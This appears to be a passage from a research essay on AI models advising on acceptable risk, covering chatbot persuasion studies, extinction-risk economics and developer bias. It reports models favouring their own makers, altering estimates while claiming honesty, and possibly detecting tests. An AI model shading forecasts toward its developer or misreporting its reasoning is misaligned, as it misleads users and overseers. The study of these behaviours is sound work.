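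Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but when one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combinations made about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate, so a user would have heard six or seven false claims in a few minutes. The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

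Newer models may make fewer errors, but errors are a serious problem for questions about risk, where a persuasive reply will naturally include many accident rates and death tolls. Someone who lives near a planned plant cannot quickly check 22 figures. A model that recommends a limit based on two or three figures with named sources would probably persuade fewer people, but its readers would have a better chance of spotting a mistake.

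*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The chatbots moved American voters by up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and Canadian and Polish voters by around 10. These effects were larger than those of typical political video adverts, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Another experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, which is closer to a question of societal risk than a choice between candidates.

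The chatbots were not equally accurate on both sides. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". This is a problem if a model is meant to be neutral by arguing whichever side the user requests. It could argue equally hard for supporters and opponents of a nuclear plant and still give one side more false claims.

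*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares chatbots with political advertising. In the first of its two experiments, support for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees charged to state residents rose by an average of 20 percentage points with chatbots and 13.5 with a short campaign video. On the minimum wage, chatbots moved people by about 14 points, and an advert from an earlier study would have moved the same sample by an estimated 6.

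Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok the least. But when users want help thinking through a policy question, newer versions of Grok usually reach a verdict and newer versions of Claude rarely do. A model's persuasiveness is therefore a poor guide to how much it will steer people who haven't asked for an argument. Chen and colleagues also found that telling GPT-4.1 to use facts made it less persuasive, so the earlier result does not hold for every model.

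*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive. The debaters had to type, so they couldn't use their voice and presence, which they would have at a public hearing about a reactor.

### Conversations without instructions to persuade

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, studied conversations closer to ordinary advice. They asked 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models, none of which was instructed to persuade. Most participants discussed policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel. About half of the 65 proposals concerned rules for AI chatbots, and one was to encourage new nuclear plants that minimise waste and safety risks.

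About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on national policy and 1.30 on chatbot rules. Some of that movement is noise, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice.

To judge whether the changes were good ones, the researchers then compared them with the results of deliberative polls, in which people answer the same questions before and after something like a citizens' assembly. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chats, while the group that discussed travel showed no such pattern. This is the best evidence for letting models engage with such questions, since it suggests that their influence can resemble that of informed discussion.

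Two findings give reason for caution. The first is that opinions spread out slightly after the chats, whereas the polls had brought them closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that sycophancy was the cause but did not confirm it, and the increase in spread was not clearly larger than in the travel group. The second is that all six models had very similar effects, which weakens the case for relying on a market of chatbots with different leanings.

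A model's political lean can also influence people who only want information. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss political issues with a chatbot to learn about them, and the voters became up to 5 percentage points more likely to share its preferences. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues gave people a liberal, conservative or neutral model without telling them which. Participants formed opinions on obscure policies and then, as mayor of an imaginary city, divided money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Those given a biased model moved towards its side, even when it opposed their own. Few people have a settled view on what chance of a laboratory escape is acceptable, so models may influence opinions on that question as easily as they did on the obscure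 policies.

People's opinions seem to be more stable on issues they already care about. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans each chose an issue that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The conversations changed how people felt about the two parties but hardly changed their own positions, and most of the effects had disappeared a month later. The chatbot had to hold a view and stay civil, without trying to win. The study is some evidence for open recommendations, because it suggests that a model can disagree with users without changing their minds.

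In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT had produced arguments for both answers on different occasions. The advice swayed even people who knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. Users may therefore misjudge whether a recommended risk limit has affected them, which also makes it hard to interpret the figure of 44 per cent who reported a change of view.

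An experiment on requested advice would have people ask about the same plant and randomly assign them a neutral reply, a conditional recommendation or an outright one. Fresh and Shin (2026) explain in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that random assignment in such a design measures the effect of the policy behind the replies and cannot isolate the effect of any particular argument. Two users may start with the same kind of reply but have very different conversations because one asks careful questions and the other insults the chatbot. The policy's effect is still the right thing to measure for a developer choosing between policies. The researchers would also need to ask participants a month later whether they could still give reasons for their view.

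### How often people ask, and how far they trust the answer

Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. Questions about acceptable risk would mostly fall in the first category, though the analysis gives no separate figure for them.

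Even a small share of conversations can involve many people. If there were 100 million conversations a day, an illustrative figure from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), 0.01 per cent would be 10,000 daily requests for a voting recommendation. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots in the United States were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong.

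Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Depending on the topic, 63 to 70 per cent trusted chatbots at least somewhat for accurate information on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, though on most topics they trusted experts, search engines and friends more. Of weekly users, 31 per cent used chatbots for personal support, such as help with important decisions. The survey probably overstates how far the whole country relies on AI, because its respondents came from an online panel and 93 per cent had used a chatbot, compared with 58 per cent of the British public in a 2026 Ipsos study.

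Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025 for users who let the model decide what matters, which is different from trusting its facts. They used an AI classifier so that nobody had to read the conversations. A case counted as severe if the user systematically handed moral judgement to the model, for instance by writing that they trusted only its ethical guidance. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations were severe cases.

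Milder forms of dependence were more common. The researchers also looked for conversations in which the model could distort a user's beliefs or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds made up about 5 per cent of conversations about society and culture and under 1 per cent of those about software development. Most of the moral verdicts concerned partners, relatives and colleagues, so the pattern may not extend to questions about reactors. But users who asked for verdicts rarely pushed back, and they gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than users gave other conversations one.

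This adds to the doubts about whether users will examine the reasons for a recommendation. It also means that a developer that trains models on user ratings may end up rewarding replies that do most of the user's thinking. Sharma and colleagues think deference can be sensible, as when people rely on a doctor, but they worry about judgements that don't reflect the person's own values. They found no user who recognised in the same conversation that this had happened, but someone whose values had shifted without their noticing would not have said so. The danger is smaller with a conditional recommendation, which leaves the choice of values to the user.

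### Whether labels and warnings help

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that users know they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), which reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults, found that this does almost nothing to reduce persuasion. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. It moved people 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they were talking to a chatbot.

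A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide its aim. The effect on them fell to 6.3 points. They also argued back more and thought worse of the campaign.

A general warning about chatbots can reduce how much they change people's opinions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present one side selectively. The warning cut opinion change by about 48 per cent. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference, and people's trust in AI did not fall significantly.

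These results give some support to open recommendations, since stating a model's lean is a disclosure of this kind. But the experiments tested warnings about manipulation, and a polite statement of opinion may make people much less wary than those warnings did. About half the effect also remained despite the warnings, so the recommendation still needs to be right even when the lean is disclosed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may stop noticing a disclosure after seeing it many times.

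Warnings can make people resist good information too. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the consensus among academic economists. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people believed it was politically biased. A warning at the top of a reply about the nuclear plant might similarly lead an anxious neighbour to dismiss a correct estimate of deaths from coal smoke. The disclosure would probably work better next to the recommended limit, which depends on the model's judgement, with sources given for the estimates so the neighbour can check them.

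## When the risk in question is AI itself

If a legislator's aide asks Claude how likely a disaster must be before the government should stop Anthropic from deploying its next model, Claude is being asked to recommend a limit on the company that trained it. Claude also has less to go on than it would for a question about a nuclear reactor, because no regulator seems to have set a tolerable chance of an AI catastrophe for it to cite.

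### What models answer when asked for a probability

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median estimate was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models gave estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Most models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

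The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which worded the question slightly differently, found a mean of 50.5 per cent among people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Informed opinion has not settled near 10 per cent, though an aide who consulted five chatbots could easily conclude that it had.

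The models' 241 judgements are probably not independent. Their training data may well have included the 2023 results, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but did make the models less certain. At the maximum reasoning setting, the top of their stated range rose by 2.7 percentage points.

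Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, about 12 per cent where an American model would give 10. The evidence for this difference is weak, because a joint test of all the regions found no clear effect. Estimates varied more with price, with a typical model's estimate rising from 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Expensive models tend to be more capable.

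The models' median answer is twice the researchers', although the models' mean is lower. The higher median is some evidence that commercial interest isn't making the models play down AI risk. It is only weak reassurance that they are unbiased, because a developer can also profit when its product sounds powerful enough to be dangerous.

### Why an estimate is not a limit

The aide can't tell from an estimate of 10 per cent whether that risk is too high. In the 2023 survey, 15.6 per cent of researchers thought much faster AI progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future, and 4.8 per cent preferred much slower progress. Voters also treat the size of a risk and its acceptability as separate questions. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to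 cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their top two issues.

Kauk's question also asks for a different probability from the one the aide needs. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the risk into four steps. Let $p_1$ be the chance that somebody builds AI able to do all economically valuable work, $p_2$ the chance that it then takes over the important decisions, $p_3$ the chance that its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start, and $p_4$ the chance that goals which began well go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Then

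$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

Someone who puts every step at 50 per cent gets a total of 19 per cent. But a government deciding whether to allow such a system needs to know the risk if somebody builds it. Setting $p_1$ to 1, with the other steps unchanged, doubles the total to 37.5 per cent. Stopping one company removes only part of that risk if its competitors carry on.

### How much extinction risk a planner would accept

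Economists have tried to calculate a limit by weighing the risk against faster growth. In 2024 Charles Jones considered an AI that raises consumption by a fraction $g$ each year and has a yearly chance $\delta$ of killing everyone. If a year of life is worth $v$ times a year's consumption, running the AI a little longer is worthwhile while

$$g > \delta v$$

Jones started with $v = 6$. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, society should go ahead, because 0.10 exceeds 6 × 0.01, or 0.06. As people get richer, staying alive matters more to them relative to extra consumption, so $v$ rises. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, $v$ reaches 10 after 40 years, and society should then stop. By then people consume 55 times as much, having run a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, society might stop after four and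 a half years and a total risk of about 4 per cent. With a yearly risk of 2 per cent, it should never start.

Growiec and Prettner ask a simpler question about a single gamble. With probability $p$, the AI kills everyone at once, and otherwise growth is much faster for ever. They measure the value of a future with growth rate $g$ as

$$W(g) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,\frac{(C_0e^{gt})^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}\,dt$$

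Here $t$ is time in years, and $C_0$ is today's consumption as a multiple of the level at which being alive is worth no more than being dead. A higher $\theta$ means that extra consumption loses its value faster, and a higher $\rho$ means that the planner gives the future less weight. Extinction counts as zero. The planner is indifferent when $(1-p)\,W(g_{\text{AI}}) = W(g_0)$, so the highest acceptable risk is

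$$p^* = 1 - \frac{W(g_0)}{W(g_{\text{AI}})}$$

Take growth of 1.75 per cent a year without the AI and 30 per cent with it, $\rho = 0.03$ and $\theta = 1.5$. Growiec and Prettner's published results correspond to a $C_0$ of about 47,000. The future is then worth 66.429 without the AI and 66.615 with it, which makes $p^*$ about 0.28 per cent, or 1 in 360. (The paper's text gives 0.0028 per cent, but its table agrees with the calculation here.)

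Thirty per cent growth buys so little because wellbeing has a ceiling when $\theta$ is above 1, and these assumptions put people today within half a per cent of it. That is hard to believe. If someone now consumes $47,000 a year, a $C_0$ of 47,000 implies that life would still be worth living on slightly more than a dollar a year. Suppose the break-even level is $1,000 instead, so that $C_0$ is 47. The thresholds change a great deal:

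| How fast extra consumption loses value | Highest acceptable risk, $C_0$ = 47,000 | Highest acceptable risk, $C_0$ = 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly ($\theta$ = 1) | 45% | 68% |
| Faster ($\theta$ = 1.5) | 0.28% | 9% |
| Fastest ($\theta$ = 2) | 0.001% (1 in 87,000) | 1.2% |

A 10 per cent risk is acceptable in the first row but not in the other two. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of $\theta$ above 1, which match most estimates of how individuals behave. They warn, however, that nobody knows whether such estimates apply to the survival of humanity.

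Giving more weight to future lives can raise or lower the acceptable risk. A planner who cares more about the future uses a lower $\rho$, and one who also counts how many people will be alive subtracts the rate of population growth from it. With $C_0$ at 47,000 and $\theta$ at 1, cutting $\rho$ from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent raises the acceptable risk from 45 to 88 per cent, because the survivors' growing wealth counts for longer. With $\theta$ at 1.5, the same change lowers it from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent, because a patient planner can get nearly all the benefit of growth by waiting and has more to lose from extinction.

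Discounting also makes the planner willing to accept extinction if it is far enough away, which many people would reject. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, with $\theta$ at 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after the AI took over, because everything after that date carries about 0.28 per cent of the weight of the whole future.

The calculation leaves out who gets the new wealth and whether anyone agreed to the gamble. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the actual decision, and suspect that these leaders fear extinction less than most people do.

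### What the public would accept

Surveys suggest much less appetite for risk than the first row of the table does. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians, half of whom would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years. However, people who prefer a 0.5 per cent risk to a 5 per cent risk would not necessarily accept 0.5 per cent, and respondents did not have to give up anything for the delay.

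In the same survey, 94 per cent wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. Applied to an event that would kill all 8 billion people, that standard allows a chance of about 1 in 53 million a year. Few respondents probably had such a number in mind. Noetel's claim that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying also depends on treating forecasts of one possible catastrophe as a steady number of deaths each year, which people who worry about disasters tend to dispute.

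American pollsters ask about conditions for building AI rather than numerical levels of risk. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, a majority thought developers should never build expert-level AI, or should build it only after confirming that people can control it. The institute also found that 64 per cent wanted an immediate pause until somebody proves the technology safe. Taken literally, that would require zero risk, a standard that no reactor or aircraft meets.

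A few people have looked to the atomic bomb for a limit on acceptable risk from AI. Before the first test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to do a similar calculation for losing control of a superintelligent system. Compton's limit is stricter than every threshold in the table, but he was deciding about a weapon, which offered no prospect of 30 per cent growth.

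Nuclear limits are only partly useful for AI. A 10 per cent risk of extinction, spread evenly over a century, is about 1 in 950 a year for everyone alive. That is ten times Britain's limit for a member of the public and a hundred times the draft limit for accidents that kill 100 or more. But lowering the draft limit in proportion to the death toll would allow extinction only once in 8 trillion years, and nobody could show that an AI system, or almost anything else, meets that limit.

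### Tests for self-interest

With limits this far apart, a small bias in the adviser could easily go unnoticed. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for such a bias by asking models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. The user mentioned in passing that they might invest in one of six AI companies. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

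A model could reasonably have taken that question to be about the named company's prospects. So in a second test, the user quoted a tweet arguing that language models will not lead to human-level AI, and asked how likely *any* company was to prove it wrong. A specific company appeared only as a tag in the tweet. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic, and Gemini still showed the opposite tendency.

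The same lean can affect which evidence a user sees. In a third test, a user with an interesting job was offered a duller but better-paid one and asked for relevant research papers. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape their own jobs in 50 per cent of replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15 per cent when the user already worked there. Someone who saw only one of these replies could not have noticed the difference.

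These biases were mostly small, and the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results don't rank companies fairly. But they show that an interest can shift a forecast, which is supposed to be the factual part of an answer about risk.

Good intentions can also bias a model's estimates. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. Several Claude models revised their figures until they fell on that side, while writing in their reasoning that they were giving an honest estimate. A model trained to care about humanity might raise its estimate of AI risk to encourage caution, though nobody has tested that.

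Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They scored partiality on a scale where 1 means a model is always favourable to its maker and always unfavourable to the others. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The scores for Alibaba, Meta and Google were too close to zero to count as evidence of bias. OpenAI's models therefore looked impartial in the other study's forecasts but slightly partial when discussing scandals in this one, so impartiality on one task doesn't guarantee impartiality on another.

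At each of the four companies with a measurable bias, the newest model was the least biased. Either the bias is shrinking or newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested. Finke and Casper can't tell whether the companies intended the bias, caused it by accident or trained models that developed it on their own. They do point to a tension in the document that sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude, where Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed but also to be cautious about harming the company's reputation.

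Both studies compare one AI company with another, so neither could detect a bias in favour of the whole industry. That bias would matter most to the aide, whose limit would bind every developer. Researchers could reveal it by asking a model to set risk limits for a reactor and for an AI system with the same benefit and death toll.

### What to do about the conflict of interest

The model could abstain, as a judge would if they owned shares in a company on trial. But another judge would then hear the case, whereas the aide may have nobody else to ask if a chatbot declines to answer. Abstaining can also benefit the developer that trained the model to do so, because silence favours continued deployment when companies don't need permission to release AI systems.

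If a model recommends a limit, its developer could steer it towards a lax one, or towards a strict one that only large companies can afford to meet. The model can avoid most of this danger by setting out the estimates, the thresholds and the public's answers without recommending a level, which would still help the aide far more than a refusal.

Disclosing a conflict of interest has little downside, but current models do it inconsistently. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict in 55 per cent of replies when the job offer came from Anthropic, and in 6 per cent when the user already worked there. When asked about an AI bubble, Claude models often noted a conflict in their reasoning but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. A user who reads "Anthropic made me" still can't tell which way to correct the answer, or by how much. The model may be unable to supply that information,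 since Betley and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to detect their own bias. A developer that has measured the bias could tell users its direction and size.

Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers use models from more than one company. This should help with questions about a single developer. For instance, the aide could ask Gemini about Anthropic's model and Claude about Google's. It helps less with questions about AI risk in general, because the models share much of their training data and their makers all sell AI.

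Hiding the company's name may work better. Betley and colleagues had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex pick the best of several answers, each labelled with the model that had supposedly written it, and both tended to favour labels from their own company. Asking for a fair assessment removed this bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers, without the labels, removed it in both. The aide could likewise describe "a new system from a large developer" without naming the company.

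The remaining option is to refer the aide to independent bodies, which the public seems to want. Gallup found that 72 per cent of Americans think independent experts should conduct safety tests, while 16 per cent would let each company write its own rules. Britain, the United States and South Korea have set up AI safety institutes that could supply evidence about particular systems. Testers can estimate how dangerous a system is, but how much danger a country should accept is up to legislators, so the question would eventually return to the aide's own office.

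A reply that combines these responses might read:

> An AI company trained me, and a strict limit could cost it money, so I suggest checking my figures against a source that doesn't sell AI. I know of no official limit. Economists' answers depend mostly on how much great wealth would improve already comfortable lives. If it would keep improving them, their models can justify a 45 per cent risk of extinction. If extra wealth would soon stop helping, the models justify far less, in one case 1 in 87,000. Half the people in an Australian survey would refuse a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. None of this settles who should get the wealth, or whether people should have to bear a risk they never agreed to. I can make the case for a limit near zero or for a looser one.

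The reply still presents the choice as a trade-off between survival and wealth, because the economists framed it that way. An aide who cares more about consent, or about the diseases AI might cure, should ask the model to start from those concerns.
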